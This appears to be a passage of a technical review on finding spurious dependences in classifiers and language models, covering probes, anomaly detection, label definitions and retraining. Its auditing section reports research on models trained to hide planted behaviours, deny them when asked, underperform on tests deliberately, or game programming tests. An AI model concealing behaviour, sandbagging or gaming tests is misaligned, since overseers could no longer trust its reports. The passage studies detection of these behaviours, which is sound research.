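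Attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the signal. The maps were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes highlighted the signal in normal networks, which would lead a tester to report a dependence that didn't exist. On images without the signal, explanations of faulty and normal networks were too similar to identify the faulty ones reliably, so a tester who didn't know about the shortcut and inspected ordinary images could miss it.

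In a further experiment, 200 people judged whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, with the help of three kinds of explanation or none. None of the explanations helped people detect the classifier's dependence on a spurious signal if they hadn't been warned that such signals were possible. When they had been warned, the only kind that helped measured the model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies, such as stripes, and it helped only when the signal was visible.

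Explanations have still repeatedly uncovered non-obvious problems in accurate models, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes. One method it describes, SpRAy, clusters attribution maps from many images to reveal recurring strategies. Looking for patterns across a dataset is more promising than inspecting single images, but it often requires choosing a suspected attribute in advance. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for image regions linked to a recorded attribute such as sex, which a network may recognise in an X-ray even when people can't. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that averaging such evidence over a dataset assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image.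 Its method allows for several locations, but it also starts from known attributes.

### Asking a language model what influenced it

A tester can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the reply is another output of the same predictor and may be wrong. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first, asking a model about the behaviour often produced an admission. The researchers then trained the models on similar conversations with the admissions removed, which made admissions much rarer but left the behaviours in place.

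The researchers tried to make the models more honest by adding to their internal activations a direction associated with honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

Sheshadri and colleagues taught these models to conceal their behaviour, so the results don't show how often an ordinary model misreports a shortcut. But a tester can check any such report with a paired test. For example, to check a report that the patient's gender didn't affect the model's advice, the tester can change the gender and compare the answers.

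### Stored and used information

With access to the internals, a tester can examine a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. The tester can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a feature such as the scanner from these activations. If the probe succeeds in one layer, that layer contains information about the scanner. But the network may not use that information. In the fetal ultrasound network, for example, the directions for the scanner were almost unrelated to those used to classify the view.

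The distinction is clearest in the final layer. Suppose the activations there form a vector *h*, and the network calculates its score as *w*ᵀ*h*. Let *u* be a direction of length 1 from which a probe can read the scanner. Removing that direction from the activations gives

$$h'=h-(u^\top h)\,u, \qquad w^\top h' - w^\top h = -(w^\top u)(u^\top h).$$

The probe can identify the scanner if *u*ᵀ*h* differs between scanners, but whether removing that component changes the score also depends on *w*ᵀ*u*. For example, if *h* has one component for tissue and one for the scanner, and *w* is (3, 0), the probe identifies the scanner perfectly, but removing the scanner component does not change the score.

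A probe can also succeed because the scanner is correlated with something else, such as the disease. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that test one concept at a time in this way, because they flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with one another.

To find out what the network uses, the tester has to change the activations and run the rest of the calculation. One way is to record the activations for two inputs and copy some from one run into the other. Suppose two scans of the same slide get different diagnoses, and all the information passes through a layer of 1,024 units. Copying the whole layer from one run reproduces that run's diagnosis, so the halving argument applies here too, and ten further runs with mixtures of the two sets of activations will identify a unit that affects the diagnosis. This avoids the problem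 that a scanner affects every pixel, since only a few internal units may respond to it.

However, the unit may not correspond to anything recognisable, and the mixed activations may never occur together on a real input. Another unit may also compensate when one is removed, so the network may use the feature even if the effect is small.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe a feature from the inputs that activate it. The method helps when the tester has no suspected cue to train a probe for, and it needs neither BEE's vocabulary nor ShortcutProbe's labelled errors. An active feature, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present, so the tester still has to alter the feature and see whether the output changes.

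### Scoring single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measure how much each neuron in a network's last internal layer responds to a spurious part of the image. For image *j*, let *Bᵢⱼ* be the region that a heat map highlights for neuron *i*, and let *Mⱼ* be the spurious region, which someone has marked in advance. The neuron's spurious score is the average share of the highlighted region that lies inside the marked one:

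$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|B_{ij}\cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}.$$

A neuron that always highlights 100 pixels, 80 of them on the spurious object, has a score of 0.8.

The researchers applied the score to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. A convolutional network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37% when they inserted one. Its neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8. Some consistently responded to the patch, some to the lesion, and others switched between them from image to image.

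Disconnecting every neuron that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%, which suggests that the high-scoring neurons were not mainly responsible for the shortcut. Retraining just the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, although average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The neurons' average score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, so they responded to the patches about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that how the final layer combines neurons matters more than whether some neurons respond to the patch.

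Core and spurious features also share parts of the network. Le and colleagues looked for connections specific to benign images with patches and removed them. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of these connections had helped to recognise malignancy. In vision transformers, a different type of network, the highlighted regions were more spread out, the average score on the same photographs was only 0.23, and the researchers found no clear set of neurons devoted to the patch.

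The score also requires a mask of the spurious region. It suits coloured patches, but not the noise or compression of a whole image.

| Method | What it locates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A layer from which a named feature can be read | Whether the output depends on the feature |
| Changing activations | Units or directions that affect the output | What they represent, and whether real inputs produce the altered state |
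| Sparse features | Recurring internal patterns, often with a recognisable meaning | Whether they affect the output, and which patterns are missing |
| Neuron spurious score | Neurons that respond to a marked part of the image | How much those neurons affect the output |

### Detecting unusual internal processing

These methods mostly start with a feature or a component. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead starts with cases in which a model works as intended, and flags new inputs that the model processes differently. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed the idea in 2022. Its main example is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. On trusted data, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. On a new input, it might predict the same normal-looking picture for a different reason, namely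 that a thief will tamper with the cameras.

How unusual an input looks does not reliably show whether the model processes it in an unusual way. For the chest X-ray model, the aim would be to distinguish a diagnosis based on the lung from one based on the chest tube. This requires trusted examples in which the model based its diagnosis on the lung. If every trusted image of a collapsed lung contains a tube and the model uses it, then using the tube is the normal processing and the detector will not flag it.

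Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four names from the first list, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among harder questions with new names from both lists.

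One detector measured how far the activations *h* for a new question were from those for trusted questions. If *μ* is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

One detector treated a shift as large if the trusted activations rarely varied in that direction. Other detectors used sparse features or estimates of how the answer would change if the researchers replaced parts of the activations. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the detectors.

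| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 | Faulty rule not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but did no better than guessing on several other tasks, and none worked for every task and model. The science result is hard to interpret because "true" was the correct answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones. But the detectors failed on sentiment, and on population with Llama, even though the models had learned the faulty rule.

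The detectors' success on modular arithmetic with Mistral is also doubtful. They scored 0.88 even though Mistral had hardly learned the faulty rule, so they must have been responding to something other than faulty reasoning, perhaps the kind of name. Detection had been easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the data with only two names, which also suggests that detectors can respond to the name itself.

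With Mistral, the detector based on Mahalanobis distance did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer (0.83) as when it didn't (0.79). If the detector was responding to the reasoning, it could flag a right answer reached for the wrong reason, which an accuracy test can't do. Combining detectors helped little. The activation-based detectors mostly made the same distinctions, and adding estimated effects on the answer didn't improve performance.

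Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of anomalous inputs and flags 20% of normal ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.88. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, it will flag 80 of them and 1,980 normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a different approach, which measures how far a model's output can be attributed to trusted data.

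### Comparing the two kinds of access

Few experiments have compared open and closed access on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two auditing exercises from 2025. In one, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model, though four teams are too few to judge the value of particular tools with much confidence. In the other, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

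AuditBench makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, using two methods to teach the behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

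| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Needs internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only inputs and outputs, though many commercial services don't let outsiders force a reply's first words or continue raw text. A second model wrote and ran varied prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation.

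Whether tools that used the model's internals helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against admitting it, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five internal tools, compared with 40.2% with conversation alone. One of the five, an attempt to increase the model's honesty, did about 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training against admissions, the internal tools made the agent slightly less successful on average. The hardest group had the stronger training and had learned from example conversations instead of documents. For that group, no tool added more than 2.1 points, whether or not it used internals.

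These results measure how well one agent used each tool, not how much information the tool provided. One model wrote programs to pass specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse features were related to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse features related to the topic, 1 of 16 without them, and 15 of 16 by forcing the first words of replies to many generated prompts. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internals. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, since such narrow training leaves readable traces in the activations.

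In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's employer and compared the replies. It identified the dependence on employer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against admitting the behaviour.

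## When the definition is at fault

Even when a tester knows which variable changes the output, the fault may lie in the predictor, the expected invariance or the label.

Suppose a predictor that checks chest X-rays for enlarged hearts outputs "enlarged" more often at hospital A than at hospital B. It may be wrong, for example because it treats noise from A's scanner as the edge of the heart.

A predictor may fail an invariance test because the expected invariance is wrong. For example, a heart looks larger on an X-ray when the beam enters from the front than when it enters from the back, so the same width can be normal in the first view and enlarged in the second. The predictor should therefore consider the beam's direction when interpreting heart width, but the tester may have assumed that it shouldn't.

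The same label may also mean different things at different hospitals. Doctors at hospital A may call a heart enlarged when it takes up more than 50% of the width of the chest, and doctors at hospital B only when it takes up more than 55%. A predictor trained on labels from both hospitals may then have learned both rules.

The predictor's outputs look much the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester needs experts who diagnose the images without knowing the hospital or the predictor's answer.

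| Fault | What the experts find | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is wrong | The correct diagnosis stays the same under either hospital's rule | The predictor |
| The expected invariance is wrong | Under a single rule, the correct diagnosis changes with the variable | The list of expected invariances |
| One word covers two things | The same image gets different diagnoses under the two rules | The label |

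A tester who has confirmed that the variation exceeds the allowance can then proceed as follows:

1. Have the experts apply one written rule to matched cases that differ in the suspected variable. If the correct answer changes, add an exception to the expected invariance.
2. Have them apply each hospital's rule to the same cases. If the answers differ, give the two meanings separate labels.
3. Score the predictor again with the new exceptions and labels. If the variation still exceeds the allowance and the cases are equally difficult, the predictor is at fault.

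The tester should complete all three steps even if the first one finds something, because the faults can occur together.

Changing a definition is usually easier than retraining a predictor, and a tester can excuse any fault by declaring an exception. A test case for GALILEO, the physics program, has a similar problem. Its theory treats a bouncing ball as a point, so the ball seems to have no energy at the moment it stops on the ground. Physicists resolve this by counting the elastic energy of the squashed ball. GALILEO generated ten repairs, some of which Chan interprets as an exception for this one ball or as a measurement error. An exception for one ball removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how other balls behave. An exception for one hospital is just as weak unless evidence other than the predictor's output supports it.

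### Four ways to repair a concept

GALILEO and related systems offer a list of possible repairs. ORS, the system for planning programs, can add or remove a function's arguments, split a function or merge two. A later system, ABC, combines such changes to the language with changes to individual facts and rules, as Li and Bundy describe in *An overview of the ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories* (2022).

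| Repair | Example from logic or physics | Example for a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Make a concept independent of a variable | A stepchild counts as family, so the kind of parenthood no longer matters | The diagnosis no longer depends on the scanner |
| Add a dependence | Whether a bird flies depends on the type of bird | The threshold for an enlarged heart depends on the direction of the beam |
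| Split a concept | Heat becomes total, sensible and latent heat | "Enlarged heart" becomes "over 50%" and "over 55%" |
| Merge two concepts | The morning star and the evening star are both Venus | "Effusion" and "pleural effusion" become one label |

ABC finds faults by comparing a theory with examples that should and should not follow from it. In the bird example, the theory states that penguins are birds and that birds have feathers and fly. Polly, an ordinary bird, should fly, and Tweety, a penguin, should not, but both should have feathers. ABC could remove the conclusion that Tweety flies by deleting the rule that penguins are birds, but then the theory could no longer prove that Tweety has feathers. Instead, it adds an argument to "bird" that specifies the type of bird, and lets only the normal type fly. Likewise, a tester who changes a definition needs cases whose correct answers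 should not change.

Unite, GALILEO's plan for merging, requires two things to share a defining property. A shared orbit qualifies, because two solid bodies can't be in the same place at the same time, but a shared colour doesn't. Likewise, agreement on most patients isn't enough to justify merging two hospitals' labels. The tester should compare the written criteria and check that they give the same answer in borderline cases.

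### "Where's My Stuff?"

GALILEO's plan for splitting a concept is called "Where's My Stuff?". It applies when theory and observation disagree about the value of some quantity. If *f* measures a property of *stuff*, and *v* is some value, the plan looks for

$$O_t\vdash f(\mathit{stuff})>v,\qquad O_s\vdash f(\mathit{stuff})\le v,$$

or the same pattern with the roles of theory and observation reversed. It then divides the stuff into a visible and an invisible part, and defines the invisible part as what is left over:

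$$\mathit{stuff}_{\text{invisible}} ::= \mathit{stuff}-\mathit{stuff}_{\text{visible}}.$$

Chan's main example is the discovery of latent heat. Until the second half of the eighteenth century, scientists treated heat and temperature as the same thing, which made melting ice a paradox. The theory implied that ice over a fire gains heat the whole time, but a thermometer in the ice shows no change until the ice has melted. In the plan's terms, the predicted gain in heat is above zero, but the observed gain is zero.

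Joseph Black resolved the paradox around 1750 by distinguishing two kinds of heat. Sensible heat raises the temperature, and latent heat melts the ice. The plan does the same by renaming the "heat" in the observation "sensible heat" and defining latent heat as total heat minus sensible heat. The theory now states that total heat increases and the observation that sensible heat doesn't, so they no longer conflict. In modern notation, for a mass *m*,

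$$mL=\Delta Q-c\,m\,\Delta T,$$

where Δ*Q* is the heat supplied, *c* the specific heat capacity, Δ*T* the change in temperature and *L* the latent heat per kilogram. A kilogram of melting ice absorbs about 334 kilojoules, enough to warm the resulting water from 0 to 80 °C.

The definition alone can't be wrong, because the leftover always equals whatever is missing. It becomes testable when the same *L* predicts how much heat other blocks of ice need. Bundy and Chan therefore suggest looking for an instrument that can detect the invisible part, at least indirectly. Such a search can fail, as in their example of Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and general relativity later explained the anomaly without it.

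A predictor that reads X-rays may miss some of the pneumonia cases in hospital records because the image doesn't show them. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, blood tests and the patient's history. But if the tester defines "invisible pneumonia" as whatever the predictor misses, no miss can count as an error. The tester should count a case as invisible only if radiologists who see only the image miss it too.

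### When the data fit two repairs

The fast-moving stars in the outer parts of galaxies trigger both the splitting plan, which introduces dark matter, and the Inconstancy plan, which makes the gravitational constant *G* depend on acceleration. Chan prefers a split when all the observations agree with one another. Here they differ, but that doesn't rule out a split, because the amount of dark matter can vary from place to place.

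For a roughly spherical galaxy, the two explanations give the speed *u* of a star at distance *r* from the centre as

$$u^2=\frac{G\,(M_{\text{visible}}+M_{\text{dark}})}{r}\qquad\text{or}\qquad u^2=\frac{G(a)\,M_{\text{visible}}}{r},$$

where both masses are those within distance *r* and *a* is the star's acceleration. The two speeds are equal whenever

$$M_{\text{dark}}=M_{\text{visible}}\left(\frac{G(a)}{G}-1\right).$$

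If *G*(*a*) is three times the usual value at some distance, dark matter with twice the visible mass gives the same speed. More precise measurements of the same stars wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

Comparing two galaxies with the same arrangement of visible matter could settle the question. Modified gravity predicts the same speeds in both, whereas different amounts of dark matter would produce different speeds. Another test is to find a place where gravity is strongest away from most of the visible matter. The Bullet Cluster, where two clusters of galaxies collided, is one. Most of its ordinary matter is hot gas, which the collision slowed, but the bending of light from more distant galaxies indicates that most of the mass moved on with the clusters' galaxies. This is strong evidence against theories that modify gravity without adding unseen matter.

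An equivalent problem arises when a predictor makes more mistakes at hospital B than at hospital A, and B has both a different scanner and a different rule for the diagnosis. The tester has to find out which difference is responsible, by applying A's rule to B's images or by imaging the same patients on both scanners. The extra mistakes disappear under A's rule if the rule is responsible, or on A's scanner if the scanner is.

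### One label, several rules

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the label alone. It scored one model's recorded predictions for 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
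|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research; also used to train this model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

If one hospital used SEP-1 and another used Adult Sepsis Event, a tester could find a fall of 0.09 even if the patients, equipment and predictor were the same. A label that hospitals define the same way can serve as a control. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes that the definition of in-hospital death typically doesn't vary. If a model that predicts death from the same inputs also does badly at the second hospital, conflicting definitions of sepsis are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

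Cohen, Hashir and colleagues argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) that labels rather than images cause most failures of chest X-ray models on new datasets. They trained models on four large public collections and tested each on the others. The models detected an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs well across collections. For pneumonia, models trained on other collections did well elsewhere but poorly on the NIH collection. When other researchers relabelled some of the NIH images, their pneumonia labels matched the originals with an F1 score of only 10%, where 100% is perfect agreement.

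Cohen and colleagues reason that a change in the images should have harmed all the diagnoses, yet more than half transferred well. This argument isn't conclusive, since a blurrier image may hide a small nodule but not a large heart. In a more direct test of the labels, they trained one network with a separate output for each diagnosis in each collection, and penalised differences between outputs for the same diagnosis. The outputs for some diagnoses, including masses, nodules and fibrosis, still didn't merge. Cohen and colleagues propose naming such labels after their source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", but they don't estimate what share of the lost accuracy the labels caused.

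More recent work suggests that a shared labelling method is not enough. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, matched six labels across four collections and trained seven types of network. Although the same program had extracted the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels from radiologists' reports, one network's AUROC fell from 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.50, or chance, on CheXpert. Differences in the hospitals' images or in how their radiologists write reports must account for much of that fall.

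The results also varied widely. Two similar networks trained on CheXpert scored 0.59 and 0.88 on a third collection, and Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once. Some of their matching is also questionable, because they counted masses and nodules as "lung cancer", although many nodules are benign. But they also had two radiologists review a sample of the public labels, and the radiologists disagreed with many of them. The program had labelled one X-ray "pneumonia" because the report contained the words "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

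*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of label for the same patients. Two radiologists labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed which models ranked highest, and for some diseases the best model under one set failed under the other. A report draws on the patient's history, so "pneumonia in the report" and "pneumonia on the image" are different targets, and neither set of labels is simply wrong.

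Most comparisons between sites change several things at once. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), a model's AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on a second dataset. Laboratory tests had confirmed diabetes in the first dataset, but people reported their own diagnoses in the second. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes would answer "no", so correctly flagging that person would count as an error. But the patients' characteristics also differed, and the study doesn't separate the causes of the drop.

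A model can fail even when two sources define its inputs in the same way. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a model of blood pressure using only such inputs, and the model's R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, which is worse than always predicting the average.

Testers should be careful about blaming a looser label when accuracy improves under a stricter one. In *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026), accuracy rose as the agreement required for a label moved from three of five raters towards all five. The looser labels may contain more mistakes, but unanimous cases are also likely to be easier to classify.

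When hospitals do use different rules, a predictor that tracks the hospital is partly right. If it applies A's threshold whenever it detects A's scanner, it reproduces both hospitals' labels accurately, but a test that changes only the scanner would report a spurious dependence. The predictor uses the scanner as a proxy for the rule, so it will apply the wrong threshold to B's scans if B buys the same machine. Stating the rule explicitly is safer. *Foundation Ark* (2023) comes close to this by giving a network separate outputs for the labels of different datasets.

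### Conflicting written rules for language models

Developers of language models write rules for how a model should behave, and these rules can conflict. Suppose one rule requires equal treatment of all users and another allows more detail for professionals. If a model gives a nurse a fuller answer about drug doses than an anonymous user, it breaks the first rule but complies with the second. A tester can't tell whether the dependence on profession is spurious until someone decides which rule takes priority.

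*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by giving twelve leading models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. The models violated the written rules 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in the others. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

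Disagreement between models therefore helps show which rules to examine, but it doesn't prove that a rule is at fault. Models may also disagree because one is badly trained, and they may agree because they share a mistake. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people who rate answers and the training process determine which one prevails. Two developers could start from the same text and teach their models different rules.

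### Two thresholds for one diagnosis

The example of enlarged hearts shows how to measure the effect of conflicting rules. Suppose a predictor trained on hospital A's labels matches A's labels on 92% of A's images, but matches B's labels on only 78% of B's images. Both hospitals follow their rules exactly. Two radiologists measure the heart and chest in 1,000 images from each hospital, without knowing which hospital an image came from or the predictor's output. Their measurements determine the correct label under each rule. The table shows invented results for B's images.

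| Heart width as share of chest width | Images | Predictor answers "enlarged" | Right under A's rule | Right under B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 600 | 78 | 522 | 522 |
| Over 50%, up to 55% | 150 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Over 55% | 250 | 228 | 228 | 228 |
| Total | 1,000 | 426 | 870 | 780 |

The rules disagree only about the 150 borderline images, but scoring B's images by A's rule raises accuracy from 78% to 87%. A's images include 100 borderline cases, and the predictor calls 85 of them enlarged, so scoring A's images by B's rule lowers accuracy from 92% to 85%.

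| | A's rule | B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's images | 92% | 85% |
| B's images | 87% | 78% |

Changing the rule lowers the score by 7 points on A's images and by 9 on B's. The drop is larger on B's because B has more borderline patients. The rule change therefore accounts for 50% to 64% of the 14-point fall. A tester who wants a single figure can use the average, 57%.

Real hospitals may not follow their own rules, so the tester should also compare the new labels with the originals. If B's original labels often conflict with its written rule, the tester must find out which rule its doctors use. Li and Bundy describe a similar use of ABC, which starts from the correct rules of arithmetic and a student's wrong answers, then changes the rules until they produce those answers.

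Such a search can take many rounds. A data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) worked with a vet to define a disease in animals, and revised the definition 20 to 30 times after reading the notes on mislabelled cases. The tester should keep some cases out of these revisions, because a definition adjusted to fit certain cases will do well on them.

For larger datasets, software can do part of the relabelling. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI model recalculated medical scores without seeing the original answers, and clinicians then reviewed selected discrepancies. Reviewers should also check some cases where the old and new labels agree, since both may contain the same mistake.

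After finding the two thresholds, the tester can split the label into "over 50%" and "over 55%". A neater repair is based on Spectrum, another of GALILEO's plans, which replaces separate yes-or-no properties, such as being red or being green, with a single function that returns the colour. Here, the predictor could estimate the heart's width as a share of the chest's width, and each hospital could apply its own threshold.

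There remains a 5-point difference under A's rule, from 92% to 87%. With 1,000 images from each hospital, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. B's larger share of borderline hearts might seem to be one. But suppose accuracy at A is 92% for the smallest hearts, 85% for borderline ones and 94.8% for the largest. With B's mix of hearts, A's overall accuracy would be

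$$0.60\times 92+0.15\times 85+0.25\times 94.8\approx 91.7\%.$$

The mix explains only 0.3 points, which leaves 4.7 unexplained. The tester can now image some of B's patients on both hospitals' scanners and score every image by A's rule. If accuracy is about 5 points higher on A's scanner, the predictor depends on the scanner. If accuracy is the same on both, the tester has to look for another difference, such as how the staff position patients.

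## Removing a dependence and testing again

Once a tester has traced a fault to the scanner, developers can retrain the predictor not to depend on the scanner. The tester should then repeat all the earlier tests, including those the predictor passed, because a predictor that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs. Networks had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. An ordinary network was 97.8% accurate on similar images. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points when only the background was misleading, 11.3 when only the object was, and 68.5 when both were.

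The researchers then used group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which gives more weight in training to whichever group of cases has the highest loss. When they labelled only the backgrounds, the drop in accuracy from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew to 26.9. A tester who repeated only the background test would have missed the second change and reported a success.

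The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images raised a network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. When the network was trained to rely less on texture, the increase was 36 points. The test set has only 50 carton images, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

### A model with several shortcuts

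Alavi explains the effect with a simple model. A core feature indicates the correct label with probability *p*, and shortcut *j* does so with probability *ρⱼ*. The features are independent given the label. Developers have a bank of edits that replace some of the shortcuts, called "covered" shortcuts, with random values. If they edit every training input this way, the covered shortcuts carry no information about the label, and the best linear predictor ignores them.

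The predictor weighs each remaining feature by its log-odds, *λ*(*u*) = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)). Consider a group of cases in which the core feature is right, the shortcuts in a set *F* are misleading, and all other shortcuts are right. If *U* is the set of uncovered shortcuts, the group's margin is

$$M=\lambda(p)+\sum_{j\in U,\;j\notin F}\lambda(\rho_j)-\sum_{j\in U,\;j\in F}\lambda(\rho_j),$$

and the predictor classifies the group correctly exactly when *M* > 0.

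One of Alavi's examples has a core feature that is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Suppose the core feature is the lung's appearance on an X-ray, and the shortcuts are the chest tube, the scanner and the file compression. Their log-odds are 1.39 for the lung, 2.94 for the tube, 1.99 for the scanner and 0.41 for compression. The table shows the margins of two groups.

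| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | Tube covered | Tube and scanner covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| All three | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut is misleading. Its margin is the core feature's log-odds minus the total log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts, so covering another shortcut can only raise it. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, but it may not rise either. Covering the tube raises the worst margin from −4.0 to −1.0, which is still negative, so the predictor still gets every case in that group wrong.

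The predictor can become less accurate on other groups. When only the scanner is misleading, the tube helps to offset it, so covering the tube makes the predictor get these cases wrong. In general, covering a shortcut that was right for a group lowers the group's margin by that shortcut's log-odds. The group changes from correct to incorrect if its margin was positive but no larger than that amount.

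Developers only need to cover the tube and the scanner. The lung's log-odds of 1.39 then exceed the 0.41 for compression, so the predictor classifies every group correctly even with compression left uncovered.

### How many faulty edits training can tolerate

A false accept does more harm in training than in testing. The edit changes the core feature but keeps the old label, which teaches the predictor that the core feature is less reliable than it is. If a share *δ* of the training edits are false accepts, unrelated to the label or the shortcuts, the core feature agrees with the training label with probability

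$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta=p-(2p-1)\delta.$$

To classify every group correctly, the predictor needs the log-odds of *p*_δ to exceed *R*, the sum of the log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts. The share of false accepts must therefore stay below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

Suppose the core feature is right 98% of the time and two uncovered shortcuts are each right 80% of the time. Each shortcut has odds of 4 to 1, so together they have odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%. The tolerance is (0.98 − 0.941)/0.96, or about 4.0%. Covering one shortcut leaves the other at 80% and raises the tolerance to 0.18/0.96, or about 18.8%. Covering both raises it to 50%.

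A developer with an incomplete bank of edits therefore needs a much better validator. An audit of 50 edits that finds no false accepts gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8%, which is low enough for a tolerance of 18.8% but not for one of 4.0%. To get the limit below 4.0%, the developer would have to audit at least 73 edits and find no false accepts.

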